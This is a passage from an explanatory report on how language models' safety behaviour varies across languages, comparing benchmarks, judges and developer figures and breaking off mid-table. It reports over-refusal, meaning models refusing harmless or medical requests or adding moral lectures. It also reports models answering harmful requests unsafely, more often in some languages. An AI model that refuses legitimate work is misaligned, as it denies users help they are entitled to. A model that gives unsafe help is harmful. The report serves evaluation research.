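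The exact rates are less certain than the comparisons. The native speakers checked only replies to harmful prompts, and the judge agreed with them on 65% of those overall and 57% in Amharic. The off-target label also seems to cover more than misunderstanding. The judge applied it to one in eight replies to harmless English prompts and to 22% of replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to harmful English prompts. These models have no trouble reading English, so some of those replies were probably evasive or partial answers. The increase over the English rate is therefore a better measure of failed understanding than the raw rate.

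### Prompts that sound dangerous in other languages

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MORBench, a set of 8,400 harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. It has 100 prompts for each of 12 categories in each of seven languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish). For example, Llama 2 and a DeepSeek model both refused a request for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights.

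The team had a language model write harmful prompts in each language, then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded alarming. They removed any that were still harmful. From the rest, they used the tested models' internal representations to select the prompts closest to the boundary between what a model treats as safe and what it treats as harmful. The table shows the share of the final prompts that three sizes of Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused in five of the languages.

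| Harmless prompts refused (%) | English | Chinese | French | Italian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The refusal rate was far higher in English than in any other language, probably mostly because of how the team chose the prompts. The prompts aren't translations of one another, and the selection step seems to have worked much better in English. Before selection, the 13B model refused about 6% of the English prompts and 3–7% of those in the other languages. After selection, it refused 33% of the English prompts and no more than 12% in any other language.

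Other models in the benchmark refused much less, and their refusal rates weren't always highest in English. A 14B DeepSeek model refused 9% of the English prompts but 17% of the Chinese ones. Pan and colleagues argue that models may be more cautious about what they answer in languages where their safety training is weaker. That would predict more over-refusal in low-resource languages, but the benchmark doesn't include any. Llama 2's rates also don't fit the idea well, because it refused most in English, which the team says made up about 90% of its training data.

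Harmless requests to clean up abusive language can also look suspicious, because the text contains the kind of language that models learn to avoid. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning, as a moderator or researcher might want. Nine models refused between 3% and 32% of the English posts, depending on the model and dataset. These refusals include replies that did the rewriting but added a moral lecture.

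Five of the smaller models were then tested in other languages. Spanish posts had the highest refusal rates, and Google's Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of them. Chinese posts had the lowest, down to 0.44% with GPT-4o mini. French and German fell in between. Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource languages, so the amount of available text can't explain the difference.

The content of the posts might explain the differences in refusal rates, because each language's posts came from a different dataset. The Spanish posts could have been more abusive, or abusive in ways that models recognize more easily. Im and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that models refused few Chinese posts because they failed to recognize the abuse. In an experiment that better isolates the effect of language, GPT-4o mini refused 11.8% of a set of English posts but only 1.1% of the same posts translated into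 Chinese. Translation might have softened some of the insults, but the size of the drop suggests that language affects refusals even when the request stays the same. The lower refusal rate meant better service here, although it might have come from the same insensitivity that lets harmful requests through.

*How I Aligned Your Model* controls the wording more tightly and covers far more languages. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version that keeps the sentence structure but replaces the words that made it harmful. One set of prompts covers 60 languages and another covers 44. On average across languages, Qwen-27B refused 3.5% of the harmless prompts in one set and 17.0% in the other. The rates for OpenAI's gpt-oss were 31.8% and 45.1%. Both models answered very few harmful prompts, but gpt-oss refused many more harmless ones.

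These averages don't show whether over-refusal is worse in low-resource languages. They may also be too high. When safety experts reviewed a sample in 11 languages, they agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked prompts as harmless. Some of these prompts still read as harmful, or could be harmful in certain situations, so refusing them was not necessarily a mistake.

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o translate prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench into Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. To isolate the effect of safety training, they compared four large open models with copies whose refusals they had largely disabled. On XSTest and the standard OR-Bench, safety training in most cases added about as many refusals in the other languages as in English. On a harder set of OR-Bench prompts, the differences between languages were larger, and refusals accounted for most of the usefulness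 lost to safety training.

Even where refusals barely differed, safety training often made answers less useful outside English. When both copies of a model answered, the judge chose between their answers mainly by how practical and complete they were. But each of the five languages makes up at least 0.1% of Common Crawl, so the results can't show what happens to speakers of languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

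### Ordinary medical questions

GPT-4o refused 46% of TukaBench's alarming-sounding harmless prompts in Swahili. On ordinary medical questions in the same language, it refused 1.5%.

The medical figure comes from *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language reviewed every translation, so bad answers are less likely to result from poor translation than in most multilingual tests. The team checked four commercial models for refusals on 400 open-ended questions per language. They counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information.

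GPT-4o refused six of the 400 questions in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2%), compared with one each in Thai and Chinese and none in English. The differences from English are probably real and suggest slightly more over-refusal in low-resource languages. But the effect is tiny, and the three other models, all newer than GPT-4o, refused nothing in Swahili or Zulu. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 questions, o4-mini refused one and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

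Poor answers were far more common than refusals. A language model scored the answers of ten models from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, safety and agreement with medical consensus. In English, 10% of answers scored below 3, compared with 23% in Thai, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu.

| Problems in answers (%) | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terminology | 50.0 | 64.2 |
| Serious lack of fluency | 39.6 | 52.7 |
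| Wrong language or mixed languages | 17.0 | 30.9 |
| Low safety score | 16.6 | 22.5 |

A low safety score matters in medicine because a bad answer can do more damage than a refusal. A user may act on a confident answer that uses the wrong term for a drug or symptom, but after a refusal they at least know to look elsewhere.

These problems varied by model. GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both groups. The other eight models, including three built for medicine, did worse in the lower-resource group, and the largest drops were close to 1.4 points. *HealMed* reports refusals only for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, so it doesn't show how often the other eight refused. But refusals alone could not explain why half of all Swahili answers had problems with medical terminology.

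### How much comes from failed understanding?

Several other tests suggest that weak command of the language is the main problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked whether models understood translated harmful requests by asking them for a one-sentence summary in English, which GPT-4o then compared with the original request. Models with 27–31 billion parameters got the basic goal right for 60.1–92.9% of requests in lower-resource languages. These figures exclude replies with no summary, so they could overstate how well the models understood. Although the requests were harmful, there is no obvious reason why harmless ones would be much easier to understand.

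A model can understand a request and still answer it badly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored the correctness of Llama's answers from 1 to 5. The 8B model averaged 3.93 in high-resource languages and 2.67 in low-resource ones, while the 70B model averaged 4.60 and 4.01. The larger model narrowed the gap by more than half, and the best commercial models nearly closed it in HealMed. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes smaller models repeating themselves, inventing content and giving answers only weakly related to the question in Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. The small models in Dahir's Somali test are the most extreme example.

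In TukaBench, when harmful prompts mixed some English with the African language, models gave fewer off-target answers but did not consistently give harmful answers more often. That is what you would expect if many of the off-target answers came from trouble understanding the prompt.

Models may also refuse harmless requests because they misunderstand them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, notes that frequent refusals of clearly harmless prompts can come from poor instruction-following as well as from excessive safety training. TukaBench makes a similar point. A model may refuse a Yoruba request because it recognizes one alarming word and misses the rest. This might explain why Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful and harmless Yoruba requests at similar rates in Aziz and colleagues' tests. Giving that model more examples of harmless requests in English would probably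 do little to improve its understanding of Yoruba.

A model's failure to understand a question can also be mistaken for safety, so *AfriGuard* instructs its judge not to rate an irrelevant answer to a harmless question as highly safe just because it contains nothing dangerous.

A language's resource level predicts over-refusal poorly. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, models on average refused less in Yoruba than in English, and refusal rates in Spanish and Chinese differed widely though both are high-resource languages. On ordinary medical questions, only GPT-4o refused noticeably more in Swahili and Zulu, and by no more than two percentage points. Resource level predicts useless answers better, although Amharic is an exception in TukaBench and the strongest models are exceptions in HealMed.

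In TukaBench, off-target answers account for the entire net loss of useful answers. From English to Yoruba, useful answers to harmless prompts fell by 11 points and refusals fell by 15, while off-target answers rose by 26. The averages don't show which prompts changed category, and some that a model refused in English may have received an off-target answer in Yoruba. Relaxing the model's refusals would not have helped Yoruba users with those prompts, because the model also had to understand the question.

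## Does the gap persist in commercial models, and which languages do their developers test?

Some commercial models still give more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, but others do worst in English. In a test that collected 1.9 million replies, OpenAI's models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese, while every configuration of xAI's Grok was weakest in English. Developers' own figures show less about low-resource languages. Anthropic publishes rates for both unsafe compliance and over-refusal, but it tests only seven languages, none of them low-resource.

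### Sixteen models and 1.9 million replies

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University collected the 1.9 million replies. They used the 315 MultiJail prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings. Each of the 61 resulting configurations replied to every prompt ten times in every language.

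Repeating each prompt matters because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The team simulated models that differed only in their general safety. This trait accounted for 24% of the variation in the simulated data with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten. In the real data, models were less consistent in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English. A single attempt therefore probably understates the chance that someone who repeats a refused request in those languages will get an answer.

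GPT-5.2 scored each reply from 1 (step-by-step help with the harm) to 5 (a clear refusal). The team counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe. A score of 3, for a refusal that still gave some useful details, counted as unsafe. Incoherent or irrelevant replies scored 0. The team treated these and replies that never arrived as missing data, which made up 0.7% of the total, far below the off-target rates in the Somali and TukaBench tests.

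Two of the researchers checked 300 replies against GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts. One agreed with 93% of the verdicts and the other with 97%. This agreement is good, but the remaining error is enough to obscure a difference of one or two percentage points between languages.

### How the statistical model separates the causes

A raw unsafe rate can't show how much the model, the prompt and the language each contribute to unsafe replies. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the pupils are model configurations, the questions are prompts, and a safe reply counts as a right answer.

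P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to 50%.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | the model's general safety |
| δ | how much safer or less safe that model is in this language |
| β | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | how much harder the language is for models in general |
| τ | the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
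| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The team set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so these terms measure differences from English.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose α = 1, a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0. In English, the chance of a safe reply is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5, where this model is no weaker than other models (δ = 0), the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%. A low overall success rate in the language could come from many prompts at 82% or a few at 50%, and the two cases would need different fixes.

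The formula can't be used to separate γ from τ without further assumptions. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the cause could be Swahili itself (γ) or a separate gap for each prompt (τ). The team therefore picked the 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed most stable across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that τ was small unless the data strongly indicated otherwise.

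The rule of thumb used to choose those 40 prompts can fail. In a simulated worst case, where half the prompts had a gap and every gap ran in the same direction, 60% of the chosen prompts were unsuitable, compared with 50% for a random choice. In simulations closer to the real data, the share was 3% to 27%. Individual values of τ are therefore approximate, but the finding about English doesn't depend on them, because it also appears in the raw unsafe rates.

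The team also hid part of the data and tried to predict it. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random safe reply above a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.50. The full formula scored 0.94, compared with 0.53 for each language's average safety rate and 0.70 for each model's. Using a separate rate for each model in each language raised the score only to 0.71. In this data, the language of a request is a weak guide to whether the reply will be safe, and the particular prompt matters far more.

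### Which models do worst in English

The ranges below run from the safest configuration in each family to the least safe, with all ten languages pooled.

| Family | Unsafe replies (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8 | 0 of 24 |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1 | 16 of 16 |

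Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. Some of these were the same model under different settings, which mostly behave alike. When the team repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, 6 of 16 did worst in English. When they replaced English with another language as the reference point, the count stayed between 19 and 22 of 61.

The gap was large for Grok, which gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English, its least safe language, and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest. Most of the gap came from the eight configurations that reply without first working through the request, which gave unsafe replies 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The eight that reason first were also less safe in English than in Bengali, but at much lower rates of 10.0% and 6.8%.

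English also had the highest average unsafe rate of any language across all 61 configurations. That average is weak evidence about commercial models as a group, because Grok accounted for a quarter of the configurations and had by far the highest rates. With a different selection of models, another language might well have had the highest average.

In TukaBench, Grok 4 gave far fewer unsafe answers in African languages than in English, which is some independent support for the Grok result. A bypass rate like the one Migone calculated for ten deployed models would not show this pattern, because it excludes requests that Grok answers in English.

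### Did Grok refuse in Bengali, or fail to understand?

Grok's lower unsafe rate in Bengali could be because it understands the language poorly. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for signs that Grok hadn't understood the language, such as a request for a translation. It found them in 2.2% of replies in the three low-resource languages.

| Grok's replies (%) | English | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
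|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 22.0 | 12.3 | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Showed it hadn't understood | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Unsafe, after correction | 22.3 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 16.1 |

The corrected rates exclude replies that showed incomprehension and requests that xAI's service blocked. English is still 6 to 10 points above the other three languages. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the models that did worst in English. They found that these models gave detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource language, which is hard to explain by incomprehension.

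The automated check would miss some misunderstandings, because it counted as genuine any reply that engaged with the content. A fluent refusal based on one recognizable word would pass, even if the model had misread the rest of the sentence. Still, hidden misunderstandings would have to be several times as common as the visible ones to close a gap of this size.

Over-refusal is a bigger gap in the evidence because MultiJail has no matching set of harmless requests. Grok may be better at recognizing harm in Bengali, or it may refuse more of everything. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a question counts as safe, so some of the apparent caution could be a failure to help.

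### The repeat on a second test set

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, another public set, with one reply per prompt. Errors in Google's service reduced the number of configurations to 53, of which 22 were least safe in English, though not the same 22 as before. Eight of the 16 Grok configurations were no longer least safe in English, while eight of the 12 OpenAI configurations now were.

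The repeat supports the claim that some commercial models do worst in English, but it is much weaker evidence about which models do. Only four of XSafety's ten languages are also in MultiJail, so a model's weakest language could differ between the two simply because they test different languages. Collecting only one reply per prompt also makes the rankings noisier.

Zhang and colleagues don't know why any model would do worst in English. Both sets consist of prompts written in English and then translated, so the originals may work better as attacks than the translations do. The team thinks this is unlikely, because a flaw in the prompts would affect every model and the pattern appears in only some families. This is a good argument that translation isn't the whole explanation, but translation could still play a smaller role, because a model that refuses very little may gain the most from a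 clearly worded request. The team also suggests that companies may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety.

### Gaps in single prompts

Even after accounting for general differences between models and languages, some prompts were much harder to handle safely in another language than in English. Excluding the 40 stable prompts, the share of such prompts was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The share doesn't follow resource level exactly, since Bengali is also low-resource but falls in the lower range.

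Bad translation caused some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and a question about drugging someone's drink became one about drinking it. A model that answers the garbled question may be marked as unsafe even though its answer is harmless. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

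Some of the gap may be cultural. The native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and judged that 12 didn't fit the other culture well. For example, a request for someone's US Social Security number may not sound alarming in a country that has no such number. With only 30 prompts reviewed, this is only a plausible explanation for some extreme cases.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft and weapons offences. The evidence for theft is thin, because at least eight of the 18 theft cases among the 100 largest gaps are the same question about stealing a car, each in a different language. The 18 cases have an average τ of 4.0, but without those eight the average drops to about 2.1, slightly below the figure for discrimination, which the team cites as an abstract harm with smaller gaps. Weapons prompts average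 2.7.

### Public prompts and small models

MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its prompts or similar ones, most likely in English. That would lower the unsafe rate in English and make other languages look worse by comparison than they would on new prompts. Such training can't explain Grok's results, which go the other way, but it could exaggerate the weakness of OpenAI's models in Swahili and Javanese. Anthropic's models may also have had an advantage, because most of the prompts come from the company's red-teaming data.

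The choice of models is a more serious limit. OpenAI's three entries are GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all small and all older than GPT-5. Anthropic's two are from its small Haiku line, and Google's six are from its fast, cheaper Flash line. The results therefore don't show how these companies' largest models behave. In TukaBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost all of its refusal selectivity in Yoruba while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 kept its selectivity, so the gap in a small model may not reliably predict the gap in a large one. Small models still matter because developers often build products on them to save money.

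### Anthropic's figures by language

Developers can test their largest models on prompts that nobody else has seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, gives separate results for English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The prompts cover 15 topics from Anthropic's usage policy and include both clearly harmful requests and harmless questions on the same sensitive subjects.

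Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to between 99.1% and 99.9% of the harmful requests in every language, and the harmless rate was lowest in English. The table shows unsafe rates (100% minus the harmless rate) and includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and cheaper model, for comparison.

| Language | Opus 4.6: unsafe (%) | Opus 4.6: over-refusal (%) | Sonnet 4.5: unsafe (%) | Sonnet 4.5: over-refusal (%) |
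|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.37 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.56 | 2.66 | 0.14 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.09 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 0.07 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 1.06 | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.82 | 2.91 | 0.08 |

Opus 4.6 seems to refuse slightly more often in Arabic and Hindi than in English. It gave fewer unsafe replies in those languages but refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. Its unsafe rate was highest in English, whereas Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, had its lowest unsafe rate in English and about twice that rate in Korean.

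Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests most often in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, the three tested languages that are medium-resource by share of Common Crawl. The other four are high-resource. On average, it refused 1.0% of harmless requests in the medium-resource languages and 0.5% in the high-resource ones, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a similar split. This is a rare hint that over-refusal rises as resources shrink. But the difference is small, Anthropic gives no error margins for individual languages, and its smaller models don't show the same clean split.

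The company describes these tests as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to perfect for the results to separate them well. It also built a harder version, with 70,000 harmful prompts whose purpose is better hidden and 70,000 harmless prompts that include long justifications or academic framing. On the standard test, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests across the seven languages. On the harder one, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%.

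Anthropic ran the harder version of the test only in English. Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no over-refusal on the standard version but more on the harder prompts, which could also reveal differences between languages. A Hindi-speaking student who explains at length why she needs an answer might be treated the same as an English-speaking one, or much worse, and the standard test would be unlikely to detect the difference.

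### No low-resource languages

Anthropic added Hindi to its list of test languages after releasing Opus 4.5, to cover the most widely spoken Indic language. The list still includes no language that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, such as Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba or Burmese.

Results in the seven languages are a poor substitute for tests in African languages. On Anthropic's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmless responses to 98.4% to 99.0% of harmful requests, depending on the language. On TukaBench's harder prompts, its unsafe rate was more than twice as high in the African languages as in English. The two tests differ too much to compare their rates directly, but a model that behaves almost the same in Korean and French can still behave very differently in Yoruba.

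Anthropic's definition of a harmless response would also be a problem if the company extended the test to low-resource languages. The definition includes any reply that doesn't help with the harm, so a muddled reply in Igbo would get the same score as a refusal.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covered the same seven languages but gave only pooled rates. The company did the same in September for Claude Fable 5.1.

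| Model | Languages | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Chinese, Russian | by language; harder test in English only | by language; harder test in English only |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | the same seven | pooled | pooled |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | the same seven | pooled | pooled |

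A safety rate pooled across languages can hide a much worse result in one of them. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests across seven languages, so 5.3% of its replies were unsafe. If each language had the same number of prompts, the unsafe rate could be about 5% in every language, or 3% in six of them and 19% in the seventh.

The later documents also show that a model's instructions affect how often it gives unsafe replies or refuses harmless requests. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation starts) includes guidance on sensitive requests. With it, Fable 5.1's unsafe rate fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%. Opus 5's unsafe rate fell from 3.7% to 1.5%, and its over-refusal rate rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The results are pooled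 across languages, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the system prompt works as well in Hindi as in English. That matters for other companies' products, which may run the same model without Anthropic's instructions.

These figures can't show whether safety has improved since Opus 4.6. Anthropic has changed its test prompts, and it says its grading is deliberately strict to catch a wider range of possible failures. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often discouraged drug use but still gave practical details.

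### Voluntary promises

AI companies made the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The commitments include a pledge to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures.

The Frontier Model Forum's narrower brief of July 2026 deals with multilingual evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, so it has less bearing on everyday requests, such as a medical question that a model wrongly refuses. The brief leaves open whether models or classifiers are to blame. Anthropic's recent figures don't help answer that question, because the company ran these tests without the real-time monitoring it uses in its products.

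The brief is non-binding guidance. Neither document requires developers to test any low-resource language or to publish results by language.

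## How far can multilingual safety benchmarks be trusted?

Multilingual safety benchmarks are reliable enough to show that refusals fall sharply in some languages, but they measure the rise in unsafe answers much less reliably, because errors in translation and judging can be as large as the differences researchers want to measure. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model judge missed 49% of one model's unacceptable Japanese replies and 63% of another's.

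To build a benchmark, researchers choose prompts, translate them or write new ones, then collect and judge models' replies. A mistake at any of these steps can look like a difference between languages.

### What the main benchmarks cover

Mustafa and Wu compared 27 safety benchmarks with ten benchmarks of general abilities, all published between 2019 and 2026. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, while nine of the ten ability benchmarks do. Researchers can evidently build tests for these languages, but few have done so for safety.

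Each benchmark received a score from 0 to 2 for each of nine features. The safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting results by language (1.44 on average) and lowest on covering dialects and mixtures of languages (0.44). They averaged 0.93 on over-refusal, and only five of the 27 systematically measured false positives.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the only one of the five benchmarks that tests whether chatbots refuse harmless prompts in several languages. WildGuard is only in English, and BanglaGuard is only in Bengali. RTP-LX measures how often models used as classifiers mark harmless text as toxic, and CSRT measures how often security filters block harmless questions.

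The table includes some of these benchmarks, two that native speakers wrote (AraSafe and BengaliMoralBench), and several that the review doesn't cover. One of the latter is CompositeHarm, from Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*

| Benchmark | Languages | Prompts | Origin of prompts | Over-refusal measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English and 9 others | 315 per language | translated | no |
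| XSafety | 10 | about 3,000 per language | translated | no |
| CompositeHarm | English and 5 Indian languages | 280 per language | translated | no |
| Singapore-led joint test | 10 | up to 699 per language | translated | no, though some prompts are harmless |
| AraSafe | Arabic | 12,000 | native | no |
| BengaliMoralBench | Bengali | 3,000 | native | no |
| RTP-LX | 28 | 38,000 in total | mostly adapted from English | only for classifiers |
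| MORBench | 7 | 8,400 in total | written by a language model | yes, but no harmful prompts |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 in total | translated, adapted and native | yes |
| TukaBench | English and 7 African languages | 100 harmful and 100 harmless, plus localized and new sets | translated and locally written | yes |

In this table, only LinguaSafe and TukaBench measure both unsafe compliance and over-refusal in chatbots. Some studies described earlier, such as the one by Aziz and colleagues, also tested harmful and harmless requests together.

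A test with only harmful prompts can make a useless safeguard look effective, because it doesn't show how often the safeguard blocks harmless prompts. CSRT tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. According to Mustafa and Wu, these filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those that mixed languages.

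The scores in the review are approximate. A second rater re-scored 12 of the benchmarks and gave the same score 51% of the time and one within a point 92% of the time. Over-refusal was among the features whose scores the reviewers most often revised afterwards, so another team might not arrive at exactly five.

### Choosing and translating prompts

Most benchmarks use categories of harm drawn from Western policies. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, adds seven categories that the standard lists lack, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. But a question about separatism may be legitimate political speech, and people who disagree about that would also disagree about whether refusing to answer it was safe behavior or over-refusal.

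A prompt may also be harmful in one country but not in another. The joint test included a request about a T. S. Eliot poem that was meant to involve a copyright violation. But the Cantonese annotator judged replies by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt did not test whether a model would help violate copyright.

Prompts can suit a test poorly even in English. Half of CompositeHarm's prompts come from a set built for multimodal models, and Shukla and colleagues say that these mostly led to invented or irrelevant replies. Their English results may reflect the prompts as much as the models.

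Translation adds more errors. Ning and colleagues checked samples of 500 prompts and found errors in 71% of a language model's Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. They then had a model rate each translation and rewrite the weak ones, and people reviewed the results. This reduced the error rates to 12% and 3%. Not every error would have changed the request, because the criteria also covered style and local conventions such as dates and currencies. The rate of noticeable problems in MultiJail's human translations was 11%.

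A translation model's safety training can also distort a benchmark. Mustafa and Wu report that SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, used ChatGPT for translation, but ChatGPT refused some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. SafetyBench then switched to Baidu Translate. A softened translation makes the tested model look safer in the target language, because the model never sees the original request.

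Bad translation doesn't explain every gap. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models that could fetch web pages. The models fetched pages for harmful requests 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. When the researchers kept only the translations that passed their strictest automated check of meaning and intent, the difference was still 23.3 points. But no native speaker checked the translations, and the size of the effect varied with the translation software.

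### What native prompts catch

A translated benchmark mostly tests whether a model recognizes English ideas of harm in another language. Native writers can include situations that a translator would never come across. BengaliMoralBench, for example, has scenarios about etiquette during power cuts and about the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity.

Native writers also use everyday language. The joint test used formal Farsi, which differs substantially from how people usually chat. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

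Mustafa and Wu conclude that native benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss, citing LinguaSafe and IndoSafety. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than "consistently" suggests. LinguaSafe relies on earlier research for its claim that native text is more toxic than translated text, and does not compare models' results on the two. IndoSafety provides good evidence about informal and regional language, but a translator could write informally too. In TukaBench, GPT-4o gave more unsafe answers to prompts with African settings even when they were in English.

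The reviewers' example from China has a similar weakness. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a benchmark built around Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% in two other Chinese-language benchmarks. The prompts in those two were also simpler and less adversarial, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from cultural content.

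Native data can also have gaps. About two-thirds of the 110 people who wrote AraSafe's prompts came from Egypt. For LinguaSafe, Ning and colleagues collected native text from online forums and social media, then used two automated safety classifiers to pick out the harmful parts. If those classifiers miss a kind of harm in Serbian or Malay, the benchmark will probably lack examples of it.

LinguaSafe's main score is also easy to misread because it averages two different measures. One is based on a multiple-choice quiz in which the model picks out unsafe prompts, and the other on the model's replies to prompts it receives directly. Both give more weight to severe harms, so a score of 24 does not mean that the model answered 24% of harmful requests.

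| Vulnerability score (lower is safer) | English | Arabic | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 33.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 | 33.0 |

Only four of the nine models tested had their best score in English out of the twelve languages. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, did worse in Hungarian, a medium-resource language, than in Bengali or Malay, which are low-resource.

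On LinguaSafe, Claude seemed much safer in Arabic and Thai than in English, but it was also oversensitive to harmless prompts in those two languages. A benchmark without harmless prompts would have missed the oversensitivity. LinguaSafe's oversensitivity rate, like its main score, averages quiz answers with actual refusals, so it doesn't directly measure how many harmless requests the model would refuse.

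### A joint test in ten languages

In January 2026, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK published the results of a joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute. The main aim was to work out a common method for multilingual safety tests and to see how well a model judge compares with human judges. The tests ran up to February 2025, so the results are for older models.

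The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, partly using machine translation that native speakers checked.

| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
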